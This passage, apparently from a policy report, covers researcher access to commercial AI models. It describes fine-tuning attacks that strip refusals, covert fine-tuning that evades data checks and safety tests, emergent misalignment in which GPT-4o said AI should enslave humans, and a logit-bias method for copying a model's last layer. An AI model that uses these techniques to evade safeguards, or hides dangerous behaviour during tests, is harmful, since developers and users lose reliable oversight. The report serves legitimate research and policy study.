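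Most of the industry did less. Leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A year later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that few companies had kept the promise. In February 2025, the Stanford HAI policy brief found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The safe harbor's advocates wrote both assessments, but an earlier comparison of company policies by Longpre and colleagues supports both and links to the documents behind each rating.

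Researchers also tried to change the law. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201, and security researchers had won one in an earlier round. In 2023 a petitioner asked for a new exemption covering research on bias in generative AI, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee later urged the Office to extend protection to AI safety research. The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not solve them. Southen's case fits this reasoning, since Midjourney could end his access without going to court.

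In 2025, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a reporting program with a legal safe harbor at each developer, and a way to pass reports on to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak found on one company's model may well work on its competitors' models too, a problem that is less common in ordinary software.

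HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, turned part of the safe harbor proposal into a standard text. It announced this text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. The protection covers only AI systems that the organization owns or controls.

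HackerOne's guidelines meet one of the main demands from 2024. Under them, a company may not decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards, but the guidelines don't specify who would settle the dispute. The AI safe harbor is also optional, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programs. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't open any more of a company's systems to testing, so a developer could display the badge while keeping its main model off limits.

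HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement of the AI safe harbor doesn't name any developer that has adopted it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. According to the article, the two companies set their own terms. OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but wants to coordinate the timing, and it asks them to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. One demonstration may be enough to prove a flaw in a website, but a researcher who wants to know whether a jailbreak works once in ten tries or once in ten thousand has to repeat it many times.

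## Attacks on fine-tuning APIs

In 2023 and 2024, four research groups showed that customers could use OpenAI's fine-tuning API to remove the safeguards from its models. OpenAI kept the service open and extended it to better models. It began to close the service only in May 2026, and told customers this was because of falling demand.

### How hosted fine-tuning works

A customer starts with a file of example conversations, each ending in the reply the model ought to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50. The customer uploads the file, chooses one of OpenAI's models and starts a training job, which can take minutes or hours. The standard method adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

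L = −Σ log p(t)

The sum runs over every token t in the example replies, and p(t) is the probability the model gives that token based on the preceding text. The loss falls as the example replies become more likely. The model in the earlier burglary example gave "Sure" a probability of 9%, and training it on replies that begin with "Sure" would raise that figure.

OpenAI looks for misuse before and after training. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it screened customers' training data with its moderation tool and a second filter built on GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. That announcement mentions no tests of the finished model, but OpenAI later described testing each one in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and advice on committing crimes. If too many replies in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer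 which category it failed. If the model passes, the customer can use it through the API like any other model. Microsoft makes similar checks on the OpenAI models it hosts, and tests the finished model in simulated conversations.

Fine-tuning APIs are useful for studying how training changes a model's behavior. A researcher can train two copies of the same model on data sets that differ in one respect, then compare the results. OpenAI also saves copies from the last three passes through the data, which can help show when a change appears. The researcher needs no hardware and very little money. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o in 2024, so one pass through a two-million-token data set cost $50. The main drawback is that nobody outside the company can examine the trained model's internals.

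### Four papers on weakened safeguards

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published the first of the four papers in October 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI opened the service, and summarized it in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds that the examples didn't cover. On the paper's own test set, the share of harmful replies rose from about 2% to almost 90%. The same method also worked on Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model with public weights.

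In a second experiment, the researchers used training examples that moderation tools did not flag, and again needed only 10 to 100 of them. Training the models on popular data sets with nothing harmful in them also weakened the safeguards, though by less. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

In 2024, Qi and a partly different team offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opens with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" tends to comply. Fine-tuning on harmful examples shifts the probabilities of those first tokens more than the later ones, so a small amount of it can undo a refusal and leave the model's knowledge intact.

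In November 2023, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues reported a similar result for GPT-4, which OpenAI then let only selected customers fine-tune. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, they used 340 examples, which a weaker model could write automatically, to remove the protections added by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of safety training. The attack had a 95% success rate, and the model remained about as useful for ordinary tasks. A month later, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues found in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* that as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could remove GPT-4's core safeguards. They also found weaknesses in two other new features and concluded that any addition to an API can create new vulnerabilities.

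In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (June 2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues tested whether a developer could detect such training. Using training examples that each looked innocent, they produced a version of GPT-4 that acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Inspecting the data, testing the finished model and filtering its inputs and outputs all failed to reveal the problem. More than a year later, *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) still treated this as an open danger, because a trained model can behave well in tests and show dangerous capabilities only in conditions known to the attacker.

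These papers mostly measured how often a model complied, not how much its replies would help a criminal. Anyone could also run the same attacks on Llama 2 on their own hardware, with no screening. Qi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning APIs bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk. They advised policymakers to oversee how people use customized models and developers to invest more in prevention, neither of which required OpenAI to close its service.

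### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported a finding that prompting alone could not have produced. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its replies were what they called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. Ordinary GPT-4o never did this on the same questions.

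The team ran several comparisons to find out why. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seemed to matter. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

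The 20% figure applies to eight hand-picked questions, so it isn't an estimate of how the model would behave in everyday use. But the effect also appeared in models with public weights, which other researchers could study without OpenAI's permission.

Betley's team found this by accident while working on something else. Such findings would be less likely if a developer approved access one experiment at a time, because researchers can't describe a result they don't expect when they apply.

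OpenAI responded in June 2025 with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues. They produced the same effect with other kinds of bad training data and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers instead of showing it examples. In GPT-4o's activations, they found a pattern linked to a "toxic persona" that predicted whether a model would behave this way. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behavior. Outside researchers had alerted OpenAI to an important problem in its own models, which the company could then investigate with tools the outsiders lacked.

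### The record from 2023 to 2027

The table shows the research alongside the main changes to OpenAI's service. The changes from October 2024 onward come from the company's list of retired models and features, except for the models added in 2025.

| Date | What happened | Access |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2023 | OpenAI opens fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two base models | Wider |
| October to December 2023 | Qi, Zhan and Pelrine publish their attacks | No cut |
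| January 4, 2024 | OpenAI shuts its older fine-tuning API and the models customers had trained with it | Replaced |
| June 2024 | Halawi publishes | No cut |
| August 20, 2024 | OpenAI opens GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fine-tuning to all paying developers | Wider |
| October 28, 2024 | OpenAI ends new training on the two base models | Narrower |
| February 2025 | Betley publishes | No cut |
| 2025 | OpenAI adds GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | Wider |
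| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI closes the service to organizations that have never used it | Narrower |
| July 2, 2026 | It cuts off customers with no recent use | Narrower |
| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of several older fine-tuned families, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | Narrower |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers lose the ability to start training jobs | Closed |
| January 14, 2027 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down along with the originals | Closed |

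The last two dates leave little time for new work. A researcher who trains a version of GPT-4.1 in the first days of January can use it for less than two weeks. OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdown on October 14, three months ahead, which is half the usual minimum notice for generally available models. The list includes no reason for the shorter period. After the shutdown, outsiders won't be able to repeat Betley's experiment on GPT-4o through the standard API.

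Customers had little warning of the wider closure. On April 22, 2026, someone noticed that OpenAI planned to remove fine-tuned versions of some models but did not offer fine-tuning for the GPT-5 models it recommended as replacements. A reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) said that fine-tuning itself was "not being removed". OpenAI announced the wind-down of fine-tuning 15 days later.

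Google offered fine-tuning through the Gemini API until May 2025, when it retired the last model there that supported the feature. Google said in its documentation that it hoped to bring the feature back and that customers could still fine-tune through its Vertex AI cloud service. A few months before the retirement, Andrey Labunets and colleagues had published an attack on Gemini that exploited its fine-tuning service. The removal may have been unrelated to the attack despite the timing, since Google attributed it to the model's retirement and kept selling fine-tuning through Vertex AI.

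Anthropic has never offered much access to fine-tuning. In July 2024, a month after Halawi's paper, it announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model at the time, through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reported that Vertex AI and Bedrock still offered managed fine-tuning to business customers in May 2026.

### Legitimate jobs that OpenAI blocked

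Some customers found that OpenAI's checks rejected harmless data. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer described running a data set through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged almost nothing. The fine-tuning service then refused the approved examples as an "unsafe training file". *Fine-tuning blocked* reported the same error, called it very common and said OpenAI had never explained what triggered it. Another user in that thread complained that a data set could pass one month and fail the next.

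One such change seems to have been a mistake. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals, previously passed on exactly same*, a developer retrained a model with the same data set and settings as before, but this time it failed the safety tests. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

None of these customers describes research on AI safety, so the threads don't show that OpenAI blocked safety researchers. But the checks could hinder such research, because someone who wants to know the worst a model could do may need to train it on harmful data, which the screening is supposed to stop. OpenAI's guide mentions no exemption for researchers.

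Screening on this scale will also catch some innocent customers. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* reported in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. If OpenAI's checks wrongly stopped 1% of 200,000 jobs, they would block 2,000 legitimate ones. OpenAI could help these customers by explaining exactly what its filters look for, but that would also help attackers.

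### Whether the attacks led to the closure

For almost three years, the evidence suggested the opposite. OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to every paying developer ten months after Qi's paper and two months after Halawi's. The company knew about the attacks. Eric Wallace, one of Halawi's co-authors, had joined OpenAI by then, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) thanks him. It also describes how OpenAI continuously tests fine-tuned models for safety and monitors how customers use them.

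The attacks may already have delayed the release of GPT-4 fine-tuning. In August 2023, OpenAI promised it for that fall. In November, a month after Qi's paper, OpenAI offered only an experimental program and said it would invite more developers as "quality and safety" improved. It also said that GPT-4 was gaining less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 had, so safety was at most one reason for the delay. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* lists GPT-4 fine-tuning as a public preview in an update from around May 2024.

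When OpenAI closed the service in 2026, it gave customers its reasons in an email, quoted by Sawers, but not on the page with the dates. The company said that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting had become cheaper and faster. "We're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning," it wrote. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for the kind of work he expects to replace fine-tuning, but he quotes OpenAI directly. Neither the quoted email nor OpenAI's published timeline mentions an attack, and no public statement from the company connects any of these papers to the closure.

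The schedule also fits a commercial decision better than a safety one. OpenAI let active customers continue training models for eight months, although its policy allows faster retirement when safety requires it. A company worried about an attack that costs 20 cents would have had little reason to wait. But OpenAI shut out new customers immediately, which does fit a safety motive, because a criminal would probably open a new account.

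OpenAI doesn't mention that it contributed to the fall in demand for fine-tuning. In 2024 it called GPT-4o fine-tuning one of the features developers requested most. By May 2026, according to a customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, the only models still available for fine-tuning were GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, all about a year old. Customers had less reason to pay for fine-tuning when OpenAI's best models didn't support it. Another user in the thread guessed that the company was short of computing power.

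If safety played a part, it was most likely in OpenAI's earlier decision not to offer public fine-tuning for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. By then OpenAI was treating its strongest models as potentially able to help people make biological weapons, and removing the safeguards from one of those would be more dangerous than removing them from GPT-3.5. This is a plausible motive, but OpenAI has not said it was the reason.

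OpenAI's stated reason applies poorly to research. Better prompts can replace fine-tuning for a company that wants its chatbot to use the right format, but they can't show how training changes a model. The July cutoff for customers with no recent use also suits businesses better than academics, who may fine-tune heavily for one paper and not again for a year. When OpenAI retired Codex, it made an exception for researchers within days. Its fine-tuning timeline has no such exception. The company can still arrange fine-tuning privately for chosen evaluators, a form of access that Charnock and colleagues place in the deepest of their three levels.

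Other researchers can use models with public weights instead. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They could also examine the models' activations. But researchers can't use these experiments to determine how easily fine-tuning would weaken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

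## Model stealing and the limits on log-probabilities

In March 2024, OpenAI changed how logprobs and logit bias work together in its API, because researchers had used the combination to copy part of its models. Customers kept both settings but could no longer see how a bias changed the model's probabilities. The link between the attack and the lost access is unusually clear, and the loss was fairly small. OpenAI and Google have since removed much more access from their newest models, with little explanation.

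*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that a customer with ordinary API access could measure the width of an OpenAI model and copy its last layer. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. Carlini and his co-author Nasr had also worked on the attack that involved telling ChatGPT to repeat a word forever.

### How to copy a model's last layer

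Just before a language model produces its logits, it has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The number h is the model's width. The last layer turns the hidden state into logits:

z = W · g

Here g is the hidden state, z is the list of logits, and W is a matrix with one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that token's row and adds up the results.

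A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width, h. Meta's LLaMA models have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so a few thousand numbers determine all 32,000 logits. Every list of logits that a model can produce therefore lies in a flat space of h dimensions.

Take a model with h = 2 and four tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

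| Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

An attacker sees only the right-hand column. The third list of logits is the second minus the first, so the three lists have a rank of 2. The rank stays at 2 however many prompts the attacker tries, so the attacker can infer that h = 2.

Real APIs return slightly imprecise numbers, so no list is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead computes singular values, which measure how far the lists spread in each independent direction. For the three lists above, they are about 8.9, 4.0 and 0. In a real model the last values are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker estimates the width by counting the values before the steepest drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six models with public weights, and for five of them the estimate was off by at most one. For GPT-2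 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same lists also reveal W up to a linear transformation. The first two lists, written side by side as columns, form a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This matrix is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix that the attacker doesn't know. Nobody can recover W itself from the outputs alone, because a model with the new matrix and suitably adjusted hidden states would produce exactly the same logits.

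No developer showed customers the logits for the whole vocabulary, and OpenAI returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. But an attacker could add a large logit bias to any four tokens, pushing them into the top five alongside the token the model normally ranked first. Subtracting the bias then gave the four tokens' true logits relative to that token. The attacker could rebuild the full list by repeating this across the vocabulary, four tokens at a time.

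### What the attack cost and revealed

The team tried the attack on five OpenAI models. It recovered the width of all five, and OpenAI confirmed that the numbers were right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
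| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the width is cheaper than copying W because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary. The team copied W from Ada and Babbage for less than $20 in total. It did not copy the matrices of the other three models, to keep their weights secure. The paper's abstract estimates that copying the matrix of "GPT-3.5-turbo" would cost under $2,000, but that figure is for the instruct version. The chat version would have cost about four times as much.

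A competitor would gain little from any of this directly. A model's width is a clue to its total size, which OpenAI kept secret for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. But W is a small part of a large model, and the method can't reach the layers before it because they contain nonlinear steps. Carlini and colleagues write that learning this layer seems to have no immediate practical consequences. They wanted to show that attackers could take exact weights from a commercial model at all, since most researchers, themselves included, had thought such attacks impractical.

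### Permission, disclosure and the change of March 3

The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but saw no good use for it, according to their blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In October 2023 they realized it would work on the APIs of commercial models, and in November they got it working. In December they notified every developer they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not. After the usual 90 days, Google changed its API. OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the team then published.

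The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything, and it chose those five models because they were the only commercial ones for which it could get such permission. It deleted the stolen data afterward and, at OpenAI's request, withheld the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. A graduate student without colleagues at OpenAI or Google would probably have found this harder to arrange.

Both companies restricted the combination of logprobs and logit bias. OpenAI's customers can still use both, but the API now returns the logprobs as they were before the bias, so the bias affects only the text. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user dated this change to about March 4 and noticed that, at about the same time, the API began returning the 20 most likely tokens instead of five.

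There is strong evidence that the attack caused the change. Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, state that both companies modified their APIs in response to it. The new rule also affects little besides the published method. But it applied to every customer, and almost none of them were involved in the attack.

The attack remained possible after OpenAI's change, which mainly made it more expensive. An attacker who sees no logprobs can still raise a token's bias until that token becomes the model's first choice, and the bias required reveals how far behind it was. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack costs a tenth as much when the attacker can use both logprobs and token bias.

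The paper lists other defenses that would have cost customers more or less than this one:

- Removing logit bias would stop all the attacks in the paper but break many legitimate uses.
- A list of forbidden tokens could replace logit bias. Customers could still ban words but not promote them.
- Random noise in the logits would hide the pattern, at the risk of making the model less useful.
- A limit on biased queries for each prompt would require the developer to keep track of all users' queries together, which could threaten their privacy.
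- A redesigned last layer with a nonlinear step in it would stop the attack and leave the API as it was, but the extra layer would be expensive to run.

OpenAI chose one of the milder options. A developer could instead keep its API unchanged and mislead the attacker by adding fake dimensions, filled with noise, to the last layer of a finished model. The team used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

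Anthropic didn't need a defense against this attack because its API had never offered logit bias. In their blog post, Carlini's team concluded that developers should design their APIs with security in mind. This is sensible advice, but researchers have reason to dislike it, because leaving out features like logit bias also gives outsiders fewer ways to study the model. People are less likely to notice what researchers are missing when a developer never offered a feature than when it takes one away.

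### Finlayson's case for keeping the feature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same property and also published in March 2024, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They wanted developers to consider leaving it in place, because it lets customers check whether a developer has changed a model without notice.

In the example above, every list of logits follows two rules. The third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. Suppose the developer retrains the model and the last row of W becomes (2, 1). The hidden state (1, 2) now gives logits of (1, 2, 3, 4), but under the old rule the fourth would be 0. A customer who had already worked out the rules would know that the model had changed.

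If the developer had changed only the hidden instructions it adds to every prompt, the hidden states would be different but both rules would still hold. Finlayson and colleagues therefore distinguish between kinds of update. If the outputs change but still fit the old rules, the developer has probably changed the hidden instructions or retrained the model without changing its last layer. If the rules change, it has retrained the last layer too.

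The rules act as a signature for the model. The researchers tested this on versions of a small open model saved at different points in its training. An output from one version matched that version's signature and none of the others. An auditor could also use signatures to catch a company that sells somebody else's open model as its own, although a little extra training would disguise the model. The paper doesn't report catching a commercial developer changing a model without announcing it.

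Customers have few other ways to check for changes. In its API reference, OpenAI tells them to watch a "system fingerprint" returned with replies to monitor changes on its side. But the fingerprint comes from OpenAI, so it can't settle a dispute about whether the company has been open about its changes. Customers could work out a signature for themselves.

Finlayson and colleagues considered the risks to developers small. Knowing a model's width doesn't let competitors rebuild it or improve their own models, since the training data and many engineering choices stay hidden. The worst consequence they could find was that collecting complete lists of probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo would become about 25 times cheaper, which would help someone using them for distillation. They concluded that developers didn't need to change their APIs.

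They also published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width, which OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to withhold. Using nearly 6,000 of the model's outputs, they found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. Designers usually pick powers of two or sums of them, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that faulty outputs had inflated the measurement. They then guessed that the model had about 7 billion parameters, but it could have many more if it uses only some of them for each token. OpenAI confirmed the figures from Carlini's team but has not confirmed either of these guesses.

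According to both papers, the known attack did little harm. Carlini and colleagues were more concerned that a later method might extract more of the model. That concern is reasonable for a developer, but it could justify closing almost any feature. Finlayson and colleagues have the better argument about the harms anyone had demonstrated. But a developer bears whatever risk the signature creates, while most of the benefit goes to customers who want to check on the developer. A developer therefore has little reason to keep such a feature unless it wants to prove that it doesn't secretly alter its models.

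Carlini's team could not have protected the feature for long by staying silent. A second group found the same weakness within months, and Morris and colleagues had already shown in 2023 how to use logit bias to recover complete lists of probabilities.

### What researchers lost

OpenAI's API change most clearly hurt Finlayson's own method. The team collected its data between February 1 and 19, 2024, less than two weeks before the change. For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers estimated that a signature would cost between $410 and $2,724 with biased logprobs, and $16,384 without them. The realistic increase was about sixfold, because OpenAI's API sometimes gave different answers to the same query and only the $2,724 method could handle that. Carlini and colleagues had a method that works without logprobs and needs fewer than half as many queries as the $16,384 estimate assumes.

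Once a customer has a signature, checking it again takes roughly 1,000 queries with biased logprobs and 32,000 without. Finlayson's estimates imply that 32,000 queries cost about 16 cents. But if the check shows that the developer has retrained the last layer, the customer has to pay the full price again for a new signature to detect the next change.

Researchers who need the probability of only one word lost much less. For example, a researcher might want to know how likely a model is to begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". Before March 2024, she could put a bias on "Sure", read the logprobs and correct for the bias, which took one or two queries. Now she can read the probability directly if "Sure" is among the 20 most likely tokens. If it isn't, she can search for the bias at which "Sure" becomes the most likely token. Carlini and colleagues needed about ten queries per token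 for a simple search of this kind, which is still far fewer than she would need to estimate the probability by counting replies.

Methods that needed only the text altered by logit bias still worked after OpenAI's fix. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies that used logit bias to restrict a model to certain words or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. These were among their reasons for not simply recommending that developers remove the setting. Morris and colleagues used complete lists of probabilities to reconstruct the hidden instructions that a developer adds to a prompt. Their method still worked because they could get those lists with logit bias alone. Both 2024 papers also proposed faster ways of collecting the lists without logprobs, and the fix didn't affect those either. It stopped only the cheapest ways of collecting them, which relied on biased logprobs.

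Some losses are harder to judge. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a forum user says the new logprobs also don't show how likely the model was to call an outside tool instead of writing text. This is the user's reading of how the API behaves, not a statement from OpenAI. For Codex, Kapoor and Narayanan counted the affected papers, but nobody seems to have done the same for the limits on logprobs.

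An earlier restriction may have hurt more researchers. OpenAI's API once had an "echo" option that repeated the customer's prompt, and combining it with logprobs showed the probability the model assigned to each word of that prompt. Researchers could therefore measure the probability of any sentence, for example to test whether the model had memorized it. OpenAI removed this combination in 2023, and customers have since been able to see logprobs only for text the model writes. Carlini and colleagues describe the removal as the same type of defense as the one they proposed, but they don't say what prompted it.

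### Which models return log-probabilities now

The 2024 change left logprobs in place on OpenAI's main models. Two and a half years later, the most capable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't return them.

| Models | Logprobs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | With reasoning switched off, according to users |
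| OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes, until they shut down on January 14, 2027 |
| Google Gemini 3 series | No |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user |
| Anthropic Claude | No |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove logprobs from their requests unless the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't be set to "none", so they never return logprobs. This confirms what EvoLink's list of removed parameters suggested about Astra.

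Researchers can get log-probabilities by switching off a model's reasoning, but people may seldom use the model that way for difficult work. A model might refuse a request almost every time after reasoning about it and much less often without reasoning. A study that needs log-probabilities can measure only the refusal rate without reasoning.

The older models in the table won't be available for long. GPT-5.1 shuts down on April 1, 2027, and users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found it the most reliable of its generation. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had relied on logprobs to judge a model's confidence asked whether anyone knew another way.

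The step-by-step search with logit bias is also harder on these models. It works best at a temperature of 0, where the model always outputs its most likely token, but OpenAI tells customers to remove temperature along with logprobs whenever reasoning is on. Its guide doesn't mention logit bias. If logit bias doesn't work on Astra either, researchers will have to go back to counting replies.

Google has changed its position several times. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reached a daily limit after three requests with logprobs. Others found that several Gemini 1.5 and early 2.0 models did not accept such requests at all. On July 16, 2025, Google officially introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service. Dong (2025) presented them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* as a way for developers to see why a model produced one word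 rather than another.

Three months later, the feature stopped working for Gemini 2.5 on the separate Gemini API. Users in the discussion *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found no announcement, and one found that the feature still worked through Vertex AI. Another, who had been trying to use Gemini's logprobs in several projects for almost a year, said access had come and gone throughout that time.

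In 2026, Vertex AI customers lost logprobs for Gemini 3 and 3.1 overnight. One customer hoped, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that this meant the models were about to leave preview. A user noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface had no setting for logprobs.

Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs and logit bias as "ignored". A program written for OpenAI's API would run without an error but get no probabilities back. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic also rejects any temperature below 1, so researchers can't set the model to give its most likely answer every time.

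### Whether the attack explains the later limits

Neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly tied the later limits to model stealing. In its error message, OpenAI states only that reasoning models don't support logprobs. The attack is also a less likely cause at Google because the company introduced logprobs for Gemini 16 months after Carlini and colleagues published it. Both companies had already made the attack more expensive by separating the two settings, and they could have kept that fix for newer models.

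OpenAI may have restricted logprobs for its reasoning models because it decided they would mislead people. A reasoning model usually settles on an answer before it begins to write the part that the customer sees. If it spent a page deciding between two diagnoses, the logprobs of its final answer might show near certainty in the one it picked, with no sign of its earlier doubt. Preventing distillation is another plausible reason, because a competitor can learn more about a model from a list of probabilities than from a single word. Removing the temperature setting could also serve security, since Carlini and colleagues had warned that leaving it unrestricted might leak logits. In their instructions to developers, OpenAI and Anthropic give no reason for restricting temperature.

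In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a Google customer called J_Kvt asked whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a deliberate decision, and whether they would return. Someone who appeared to be on Google's staff replied that the system was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer returned logprobs, without giving a reason or saying whether they would come back.

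## Early testers who leaked: LLaMA and Sora

Carlini's team got permission before it copied part of OpenAI's models, and it warned developers before it published. In two other cases, people with early access shared it with the public. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and less than five months later Meta offered the model's successor to businesses as well as researchers. In November 2024, a group of artists leaked access to OpenAI's video generator Sora, and OpenAI suspended every artist in its early-access program, including the large majority who had not taken part in the leak.

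### LLaMA escapes in a week

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Approved researchers could download the weights and then examine and retrain the model on their own computers. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argues that restricted access to large models had kept researchers from understanding how the models work and from reducing problems such as bias. To prevent misuse, Meta licensed LLaMA for noncommercial research only. It promised to judge applications case by case from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories.

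On March 3, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another, so a company can't stop the downloads by shutting down one server. The uploader may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one. A programmer posting as shawwn (2023), who helped spread the weights, said he had downloaded them from Facebook itself. If Meta hadn't approved him, its download system was open to people it had never vetted.

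Meta tried to limit the spread by asking GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove one copy for copyright infringement. That copy went offline, but Meta could not delete the files from thousands of private computers. It kept sharing the model with researchers. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* admitted that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Guzman's (2023) *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed*.

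At first, the leak was most useful to people who ignored the license, because a student who respected Meta's terms still had to apply for access and wait. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers would not.

### The senators' objections

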